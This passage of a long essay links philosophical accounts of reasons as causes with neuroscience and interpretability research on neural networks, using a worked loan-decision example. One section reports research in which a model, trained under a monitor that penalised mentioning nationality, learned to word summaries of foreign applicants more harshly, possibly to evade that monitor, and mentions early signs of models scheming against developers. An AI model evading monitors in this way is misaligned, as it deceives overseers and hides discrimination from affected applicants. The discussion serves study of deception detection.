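Many philosophers agreed that reasons could not be causes until Donald Davidson overturned this consensus with *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, these philosophers denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson took a reason to be a favourable attitude towards some kind of act, such as wanting to do it, together with the belief that a particular act is of that kind. He agreed that such a pair makes the act look sensible,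 but pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

Suppose the loan officer knows that C has heavy debts and also dislikes people from C's street. Either would make sense of the refusal. If she acted only on the dislike, "she refused because of the debts" is wrong, even though she believed the debts were heavy and wanted to avoid bad loans. Davidson thought the difference could only be that one reason caused the refusal and the other did not. The language model whose explanation cited C's debts when its decision depended on the postcode is a similar case. The debts were in the application and would have justified a refusal, but they made no difference to the decision.

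If Davidson is right, a reason explanation claims that a particular belief and desire caused the action, so an experiment showing that they didn't would refute it. On Anscombe's view, the explanation describes what the agent was doing and for what purpose, so a discovery about inner causes doesn't directly contradict it. It can still be false, for example if the officer is lying or if she approved a dozen people with heavier debts from other streets. Anscombe's defenders can answer Davidson by pointing to this wider pattern of conduct, and in practice a causal theorist would look at the same evidence.

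Davidson's claim about causes is also weaker than it may sound, because he thought the laws connecting a reason with an act might be neurological or physical laws that don't mention beliefs. People can therefore know that the debts moved the officer without knowing how her brain brought the refusal about. He later conceded, in *Freedom to Act* (1973), that causing an act is not enough to make something the reason for it. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason.

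The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that reason explanations are somehow causal "the dominant position", though it notes that some philosophers still reject it. This view is the more demanding one to apply to networks, because an explanation must correctly identify which consideration mattered, though it need not trace the computation.

### Belief and desire as tools of prediction

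Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to talk of beliefs and desires. He described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. The design stance uses knowledge of what its parts are for. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. His favourite example, from 1971 onwards, was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best few, without seeing its code. In Dennett's view, anything that people can predict well this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and he saw little point in asking whether the words are literal or metaphorical.

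He allows explanation by reasons only when it predicts behaviour successfully, which is a stricter test than whether people are inclined to talk this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic animation of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape. A chatbot's fluent conversation encourages such interpretations far more strongly, whether or not they help predict what it will do.

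Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies Dennett's idea to networks that learn from labelled examples to score or classify people. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation that has something like the structure of belief and desire and that tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation tracks behaviour if people can use it to predict the system's outputs much better than chance. He thinks an explanation can meet both conditions without describing the network's inner workings.

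Zerilli argues partly from how we treat human institutions. A council could scan its members' brains before they vote to ban tall buildings, but a short statement that it wants to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will protect them is more useful to anyone judging the decision. When a network takes over a human job, Zerilli sees a case for holding it to the same standard unless some special feature of the system justifies a different one. He adds that people and deep networks are opaque in the same way. In 1977, Marr described processes so intertwined that their interaction "is its own simplest description", and Zerilli counts both human reasoning and neural networks among them.

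His main example is a network that scores prisoners for parole. It has 80 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. The inputs play the part of beliefs about the prisoner, its learned generalisations that of beliefs about crime, and its goal of assigning an accurate risk score that of a desire. Suppose, for simplicity, that it rates people as high risk only if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10, if they have too many past episodes, or if they have behaved badly. Anyone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved first offender of 18, with an offence scored at 7, will be rated low risk. And if the network had learned to associate Hispanic heritage with criminality, a prisoner who knew that would have grounds for a legal challenge without needing to know what any individual unit does.

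Zerilli also says that justifying an action requires knowing that the stated factors really influenced it, and he proposes prediction as the test. A case from Peters (2022), *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, shows that this test is too weak. Suppose age and ethnicity are correlated in the criminal records, and a system detains people because of their ethnicity. An explanation that cites their age will predict many of the system's decisions correctly but will be wrong about the cause, which would matter to a court. Varying age and ethnicity separately would expose the error. Zerilli's two conditions therefore need a third, a test by intervention, which would bring his account close to Davidson's.

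### Looking for reasons inside the network

If the cause matters, researchers might look for beliefs and goals in the network's internals rather than infer them from its behaviour. Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), report that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed this at a conference that year. He wants interpretability research to describe a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards something that can be stated in a sentence. Finding features isn't enough for this. Researchers could find a feature that represents debt without knowing whether the system takes the applicant's debt to be large, wants it to be smaller or is merely processing the word. Chalmers concedes that there are no broad and reliable techniques for identifying such attitudes yet.

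Hornischer and Leitgeb offer a first step. They treat each unit as a possible reason for believing a proposition, and they measure how strongly it supports that proposition. The method starts with a set of situations, such as images with their correct labels. A proposition is identified with the situations in which it is true. The unit's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations across all the situations. The researcher then gives each situation a starting probability, multiplies it by e raised to the unit's activation there, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The unit's strength for a proposition depends on how far this shifts the odds:

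strength = ½ log(odds after ÷ odds before)

The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. A, B, C and the applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 3, here called D, all have the same starting probability. The proposition is "the bank approves this applicant".

| Applicant | Approved | h₁ | e^h₁ | h₂ | e^h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |
| B | yes | 5 | 148.4 | 4 | 54.6 |
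| C | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | yes | 1 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 |

The odds of approval start at 3 to 1, because the bank approved three of the four. Using h₁ raises them to about 153.8 to 1, which gives a strength of ½ log(153.8 ÷ 3), or about 1.97. Using h₂ raises them to 56.6 to 1, for a strength of about 1.47. Both units count as reasons for approval.

But the network subtracts h₂ from h₁ to get its output. Raising h₂ from 4 to 5 in B's run, with h₁ unchanged, lowers the output to 0, and the bank refuses B. The second unit supports approval only in the sense that it is active when the bank approves; raising it pushes the decision toward refusal. This is again Davidson's gap between a consideration that fits a decision and one that brings it about. The strengths can also change when the decisions don't, since the version of the network with doubled units makes the same decisions but gives h₁ a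 strength of about 4.45.

Hornischer and Leitgeb test their interpretations by intervention. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, computed the reasons vectors from 1,024 images, and found mostly weak reasons in the early layers and stronger ones later. They then took images of a given digit, found the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed those units' activations the opposite way. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. In a harder test, they took images of other digits and altered the 20 units that counted most strongly for a chosen digit, to make the network give that digit as its answer. This worked about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. The second result is better evidence, because almost any large disturbance might change the answer, but few would change it to a particular digit.

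The method still depends on researchers to supply the propositions. If two propositions are true in exactly the same sampled situations, every unit supports them equally. If all the approved applicants in a sample were over 40 and all the refused ones were younger, h₁ would be as strong a reason for "this applicant is over 40" as for "the bank approves this applicant". Sampling more varied situations reduces the problem. The definition also covers only reasons for believing something, so it leaves out the desires that are also part of an ordinary explanation of an action.

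### Can there be reasons without rules or mechanisms?

Finding the right proposition may be harder than collecting more samples. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024; in English, 2026) compares the problem to one posed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. Similarly, if all the wolves in an image classifier's training pictures are in snow, the pictures don't determine whether the label "wolf" refers to the animal or the snow.

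Demichelis then draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn what words mean by using them. A rule for applying a word would need a further rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. Developers train networks on examples because they could not write down the rules, so Demichelis thinks looking for rules behind a network's use of a word is "nonsensical".

This is a fair warning against expecting an exact definition of "wolf" somewhere in the weights. But some networks do follow rules that people can state, as the loan network does, and the warning doesn't rule out explaining a network by reasons. We can explain a classifier's mistakes by saying that it relied on the snow, without defining a wolf, just as a loan officer can say that C's debts were too large without having a rule for "too large". Demichelis himself accepts partial interpretations and thinks society should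 insist on them where systems may discriminate.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends reason-giving by distinguishing explanation by content from explanation by mechanism. Someone who asks a speaker "Why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the statement. A language model can supply them, generating the justification from a context that includes its earlier answer. Choi thinks people are in much the same position, because the process that explains a person's remark has no access to the nerve cells that produced it. On this view, brains and language models both explain only at the level of content.

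He supports the parallel with argument, not experiment, and it holds at most for what systems report about themselves. Outside observers can already go beyond explanation by content. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on model internals as giving partial explanations, though so far only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

A larger difficulty is that Choi's standard for a correct justification, consistency with the structure of the subject, doesn't require the justification to be faithful. "Your debts are too large for your income" is plausible and meets that standard for C even when the postcode decided the case. Content and mechanism also aren't the only options. "The postcode made the difference" describes the content of the application without referring to units, yet it is a causal claim that the bank can test. Experiments on self-report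 are needed to find out how often people and models get such claims about themselves right.

### Reflex, role-play or belief

To explain a language model's output by reasons, we have to say what the model believed and wanted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is difficult in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They wanted clear examples of models deceiving strategically, that is, trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, but found that the examples in earlier research could usually be interpreted another way.

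Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a trained reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have done this to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without any such aim. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation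 could settle the question.

The model may also be role-playing, since researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a part in a story. It may then be following instructions within the fiction without trying to mislead anyone. The prompt may instead have changed what the model takes to be true, so that a statement that contradicts its answer in another conversation is honest in this one. People also play parts and change their minds, but observers can usually draw on a longer history of what a person has said and done.

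How much this matters depends on the explanation. A rejected applicant in the loan experiment could say "my nationality counted against me" on either reading, and that would be enough for a complaint. "The model wanted to fool the monitor" holds only if the model acted for a reason. This is close to Anscombe's distinction between a person who jumps and knocks over a cup and a person who knocks it over for a reason. The distinction can also affect predictions, because a model that plans would probably change its wording if the monitor changed, while one acting on reflex might not. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend putting models into closely related situations and observing how their behaviour changes. They allow that the question may sometimes have no definite answer for current models.

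Zerilli wrote that the systems he had in mind were not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. This assumption is reasonable for a network that scores prisoners, but Smith and colleagues cite early signs that language models can scheme against their developers, so we can no longer safely assume that every network acts in good faith.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters opposes the argument that people should accept simplified reasons from AI systems because human decisions are just as opaque and people accept such reasons from humans. He calls this the equal opacity argument. He grants that people often misreport why they decided something, but he thinks that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it in future.

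His example is a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she soon afterwards ignores experience in another decision, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Because people expect such criticism, they tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. So even if the recruiter's reason was false when she gave it, it can become true of her later decisions.

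Peters finds support in follow-ups to experiments in which researchers secretly replaced a person's choice with another option and asked her to defend it as her own. When participants chose again between the same photographs of faces, they kept picking the face they had defended over the one they had first preferred. In a similar study of political opinions, participants still held the altered view a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

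The explanation tools that Peters discusses have no such effect. LIME, for example, varies a network's inputs around a particular case, fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, and lists the inputs that mattered most. It sends nothing back to the network. If LIME lists age when the network uses ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

Thompson describes an example of Anscombe's in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the basket doesn't match their lists, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper corrects the basket. An explanation tool's output is like the detective's list, because it is a record of what the network does and can be wrong. A person's stated reason is partly like the shopper's list, because it can also guide what the person does.

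This advantage helps later applicants more than the one who asked, because no commitment can change why the recruiter rejected her. A rejected applicant also normally sees only her own case, so she would rarely be in a position to complain about inconsistency. The rarity of such complaints is therefore weaker evidence than Peters takes it to be that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. His argument is strongest in the settings he applies it to, such as medicine and the courts, where colleagues check one another's decisions.

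Peters was writing in 2022 about tools separate from the network they explain, but when a language model gives reasons for its own decision, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. Choi's account of how a model justifies itself also applies to later decisions. After the model outputs a sentence telling C that the debts were the problem, it calculates its next recommendation in that conversation partly from that sentence. The stated reason can therefore affect later decisions, a connection Peters found missing.

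A model's stated reason can influence its later decisions without being a commitment. The bank could test how strong this influence is by showing the model applicants whose debts and postcodes point to opposite decisions, once with its stated reason in the conversation and once without. If the debts count for more when the reason is there, the statement has regulated the decision. The bank could also insert a reason that the model never gave. If that worked just as well, the model would be following whatever the text contained, though the experiments with switched choices suggest that people also stick to positions they never chose.

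The clearer difference is how widely a stated reason affects later decisions. A recruiter remembers the reasons she gave when she conducts her next interview. A language model begins its next conversation without the reason it gave C, unless the bank stores the earlier conversation and supplies it again. A thousand other copies may also be assessing applicants without that reason. The bank can fix this by adding the reason to every prompt or training the model on it. The bank would then be making the commitment, and C could hold the bank to it.

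## What recording and disturbing brain cells has explained about decisions

A loan officer can give a reason for refusing C, but she doesn't know which of her nerve cells fired. Neuroscientists can record some of an animal's nerve cells while it makes a decision, and can also excite or silence them. Their experiments show how much knowing what the cells do adds to the explanation of a choice.

Much of the research uses a simple decision. A monkey watches a patch of dots on a screen. Some of the dots drift together, to the left or the right, while the rest flicker at random. The monkey reports the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets, and gets a reward if it is correct. The decision is harder when fewer dots drift together.

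The brain's visual area MT contains cells that fire most for motion in a particular direction, and cells with the same preference lie close together. Salzman, Britten and Newsome excited these clusters with a weak current while monkeys watched the dots, which shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the cells' preferred direction (*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, 1990). Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues ran a larger series of 139 experiments, applying the current on half the trials in each (*Microstimulation in visual area MT*, 1992). The current made a statistically significant difference to the monkeys' judgements in 89 of them, and in 86 of those the monkeys reported the cells' preferred direction more often.

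The stimulation was an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it changed the cells' firing without changing the dots. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined the stimulation result with two others. Chemical damage to MT made monkeys worse at the task, and MT cells were sensitive enough to the dots to account for the monkeys' accuracy. Together, these results justify saying that a monkey chose "right" partly because its rightward cells were more active. They don't explain how the brain turns that activity into a choice.

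### An area whose activity follows the decision

Another area, LIP, seemed to be where this happens. As a monkey watches the dots, many LIP cells fire faster and faster if the evidence favours a particular target, as if they were adding it up. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced each one with a drug. LIP activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, and MT activity only weakly. Yet silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect, so the recordings alone would have been misleading about which area mattered more.

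LIP may still contribute to the decision. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as in the earlier study, on one side of the brain, and followed the effect from trial to trial. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. During the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias then faded and had nearly gone by the 500th trial, although the cells were still silent. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the same kind of drug as in the earlier study.

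Other parts of the brain had apparently taken over. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of this and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced only a fraction of the relevant cells, which would make the effect weaker and the recovery faster. Recovery can also happen in MT, where Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress cells and found that the resulting bias was temporary. So if silencing cells doesn't change the decision, the animal can decide without them, but it may still use them normally.

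A disturbance that changes behavior can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song area disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing upsets other circuits that receive signals from the area, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the area itself contributes.

Researchers can learn more by comparing several disturbances. In a 2016 experiment, also described by Hu and colleagues, mice had to wait before making a movement. Cells in a motor area on both sides of the brain fired in a pattern that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. The best explanation is that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. This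 is part of a mechanistic explanation because it describes how the parts work together, as well as showing that they matter.

### Decision signals across the mouse brain

Most such experiments look at one or two brain areas that researchers chose in advance. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration, recorded across nearly the whole mouse brain in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It received water if it turned the wheel the right way, and a burst of noise and a short delay if it didn't.

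The mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials. On some trials the patch was invisible, but one side was more likely to be correct for dozens of trials in a row. The mice were right on 58.7% of the trials with an invisible patch, so they had learned to use this pattern as well as what they saw.

The probes recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single nerve cells. The main analyses covered 201 brain regions and corrected for the number of comparisons to limit false positives. Researchers could predict the direction of the turn from activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved in many of these regions, including parts of the hindbrain and cerebellum. When they compared only trials that were alike in other respects, about 4% of all cells still fired differently before left and right turns. Just after the patch appeared, only 0.5% fired differently depending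 on which side it was on.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that this rules out a model in which only a few systems produce the choice. They could not tell whether the systems contribute differently, or whether a signal just before a turn is part of making the decision or preparing the movement. Nearly every region carried reward signals, but these may mostly reflect licking. Most of the brain's activity had no clear relation to the task.

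Even this huge data set is far from a complete trace of brain activity, because it averages about 4,500 units per mouse, in a brain with roughly 70 million nerve cells. The researchers also did not disturb any cells, so they could not test which signals the brain used. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised it.

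### Predicting a choice without explaining it

Brain activity can predict a choice seconds before the person feels they have made it. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) scanned 14 people who pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters on a screen changed every half-second, and participants reported which letter they had seen when they decided. Using activity in two regions, one at the front of the brain and one further back, a computer program predicted which button they would press up to seven seconds before that moment. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

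This prediction doesn't explain why someone pressed left rather than right, because we still don't know what the early activity represents or whether changing it would have changed the choice. In *How Predictable Are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) found that a program given only people's earlier button presses could predict the next one about as well as a program given their brain scans. The scanner may therefore have picked up a lingering effect of the previous press, or a slight leaning that the person could still have overruled. Even 100% accuracy would not settle which, because a signal can predict a choice without causing it.

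### Single cells and populations

Some single cells look like the right unit for an explanation. Patients with severe epilepsy sometimes have electrodes in their brains for several days so that doctors can find the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed pictures to eight such patients. They recorded 993 units, which were either single cells or small groups that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and roughly two in five of those responded to the same person, building, animal or object in very different pictures. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all for other famous people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

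Researchers now call these concept cells. The evidence doesn't show that a patient recognised Aniston because a single "Aniston cell" fired. Some cells responded to two related people, such as Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If only one cell represented Aniston, a handful of electrodes would almost certainly have missed it, so very many cells probably do. Each of them probably also responds to things that the researchers had no time to show. No one silenced the cells to see whether the patient could still recognise her.

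Other cells are hard to interpret individually. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it, depending on the task. Many cells responded to combinations of task and object in ways that seemed disorderly.

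Such cells can still be informative. Suppose one cell fires for a cup in the recognition task and for a shoe in the reproduction task. Its average activity is the same in both tasks, so an experimenter looking for "task cells" would discard it. A second cell fires for cups in either task. The experimenter can't tell the task from either cell alone, but can by looking at both. If both fire, the monkey is seeing a cup in the recognition task, and if only the second fires, it is seeing a cup in the reproduction task.

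Rigotti and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They could still read each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it. Mixed responses also help the brain, because cells that simply add up such inputs can pick out many more combinations of circumstances. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population's activity varied in fewer independent ways. This result is a correlation, but it suggests that a pattern no single cell carries may explain a correct choice.

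Mixed responses also occur outside the prefrontal cortex. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) gives the example of dopamine-releasing cells, which signal both how valuable something is and how much it stands out. Ba's group developed a method that separates the two components within one cell's activity. These cases support Hu and colleagues' advice to test the choice between cells and populations instead of assuming it.

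### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists have no known correct explanation of the brain against which to check their results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer, which is nearly identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

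The chip's "behaviours" were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up. Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like, since computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

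In one analysis they imitated brain damage. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

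No transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong, though someone who didn't know the chip might announce that they had found one. Each transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding, that one game happened to depend on during start-up. The result is unlikely to apply to a fourth game, and it doesn't reveal what the operation is.

The other analyses also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

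| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | Physically, there is only one type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs almost independent, but strong coordination overall | The underlying interactions are very simple |
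| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, but no effect of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

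The researchers had the complete wiring diagram and a simulation that generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so a shortage of data can't explain these failures. One problem was that starting up a game uses many operations at once. If the chip had repeated a single sum, jamming transistors might have revealed the adder. The methods also weren't designed to find parts within parts. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have helped most, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

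A designed chip may be a poor stand-in for an evolved brain or a trained network, and Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from it. A small team designed the chip in a few years, typical nerve cells have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains can reorganise after damage. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has one kind of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything they like in it.

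The objection is stronger when it concerns where the knowledge is stored. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, and Jonas and Kording damaged only the processor. Brains and trained networks instead store much of what they have learned in their connections, so damaging them may reveal more about a particular skill. The chip study can't show how often the methods mislead neuroscientists, but it shows that the methods can produce convincing results without explaining how the system works.

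### The worm's wiring diagram

Neuroscience has come closest to the chip's complete diagram with the roundworm *C. elegans*. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) mapped the connections of the worm's 302 nerve cells from electron microscope images. In 1985, Chalfie and colleagues had combined early parts of the map with experiments that killed chosen cells with a laser to work out which cells make the worm back away from a touch on the head.

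But the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note. Jonas and Kording could simulate their chip from its wiring because they knew exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs. The worm's map doesn't show how each nerve cell responds, or how strong many of the connections are.

The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show all the routes that signals take. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) excited the worm's cells one at a time with light and recorded how others in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because cells also release chemicals that spread to cells they aren't directly connected to, sometimes acting in less than a second. Activity related to behaviour is also widespread in worms,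 as it is in mice. According to *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila*, imaging of whole worm brains shows signals about movement even in areas that researchers had thought were purely sensory.

A wiring diagram is more informative if researchers also have an idea of what the circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the connections of 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system. They didn't know how the individual cells respond, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of flies. This agreement required both the wiring and the assumption that the circuit detects motion.

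### Whether to start with behaviour or circuits

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should work out what an animal is doing, and what problem this solves, before they look for the cells responsible. It also argues that showing a circuit is necessary for a behaviour does not explain how the circuit produces it. The paper applies Marr's argument about feathers and flight to neuroscience, which had since gained much better tools for studying brain cells.

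One example is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. In a 2007 experiment, patients were as accurate as healthy people at the same speeds, but needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. Their slowness was therefore not explained by an inability to move both fast and accurately. The researchers concluded that the disease makes people unconsciously less willing to put effort into moving fast. That conclusion changes what neuroscientists should look for in the brain, and reaching it took an experiment on behaviour.

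György Buzsáki defends the opposite approach in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). Words such as "attention" and "decision" come from philosophy and everyday life, and he sees no reason to assume that the brain's functions are divided the same way. Researchers who start with these words may spend decades looking for the part of the brain responsible for something when no such part exists. Buzsáki would start with patterns of activity in the brain and ask what they do for the animal. The mouse recordings give this view some support. Because they had not decided in advance where to look, Meshulam and colleagues found strong choice signals in parts of the hindbrain that many earlier studies of decisions had ignored.

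Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that starting with circuits still involves assumptions, because researchers have to choose which parts to record and which behaviour to study. Vilas and colleagues point out that scientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but understood what those areas contribute only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires. As a practical compromise, Ba suggests studying animals and AI systems on puzzles, games and play. These tasks are richer than watching dots, but well enough defined to narrow down the procedures that could solve them.

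The dispute over LIP shows why researchers can't put off studying behaviour. Jeurissen and colleagues see little reason to expect LIP to matter unless a monkey is, for example, adding up evidence over time or relying on memory. They suspect that the highly visible motion in Katz and colleagues' experiment may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence in this way. If so, the two groups silenced the same area during different kinds of decision, and only a closer analysis of how the monkeys were choosing could reveal the difference.

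## What experiments inside artificial networks have explained

Neuroscientists can observe only a sample of a brain's cells, but researchers can read and change every unit of an artificial network. Brains also change during experiments, as the monkeys' brains did when they gradually made up for the silencing of area LIP. A network's weights stay fixed unless the researcher changes them, so researchers can rerun the same input from the same state as often as they like.

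Networks can still compensate for the loss of a part within a single run. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Later parts of the network partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input.

Complete access to a system isn't enough to explain it, as the microprocessor study showed. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of networks, compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program (described in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and usually drops the names that indicate what each variable is for. Someone who has only the instructions can run the program, stop it anywhere and change any number, but still has to work out what the numbers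 stand for. A trained network is even harder to decipher because it never had a readable version.

### Addition on a clock

The best-known success is the explanation of a small network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A 12-hour clock does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network had a single layer of the kind that language models stack by the dozen, and it learned only from examples.

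Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The network represents each position by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5 these are −0.87 and 0.5, and for 9 they are 0 and −1. Two rules from school trigonometry combine them:

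cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The point with these coordinates lies at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 2 gets the maximum score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

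With 113 numbers in order around a circle, consecutive numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, and the right answer would score 1 while the next one scored 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. If they are 14 places apart, for example, the angle between them is about 45 degrees. Only the right answer gets a full score on all five circles.

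Nanda and colleagues then tested this account. The network's weights and activations rose and fell in waves that matched the five circles. Removing those waves left the network unable to add, while removing the other waves improved its performance. The waves also helped explain grokking, the sudden improvement after a long period of apparent memorising. The clock procedure had been forming gradually before the network got better at new sums, and the improvement came as the network lost its memorised answers.

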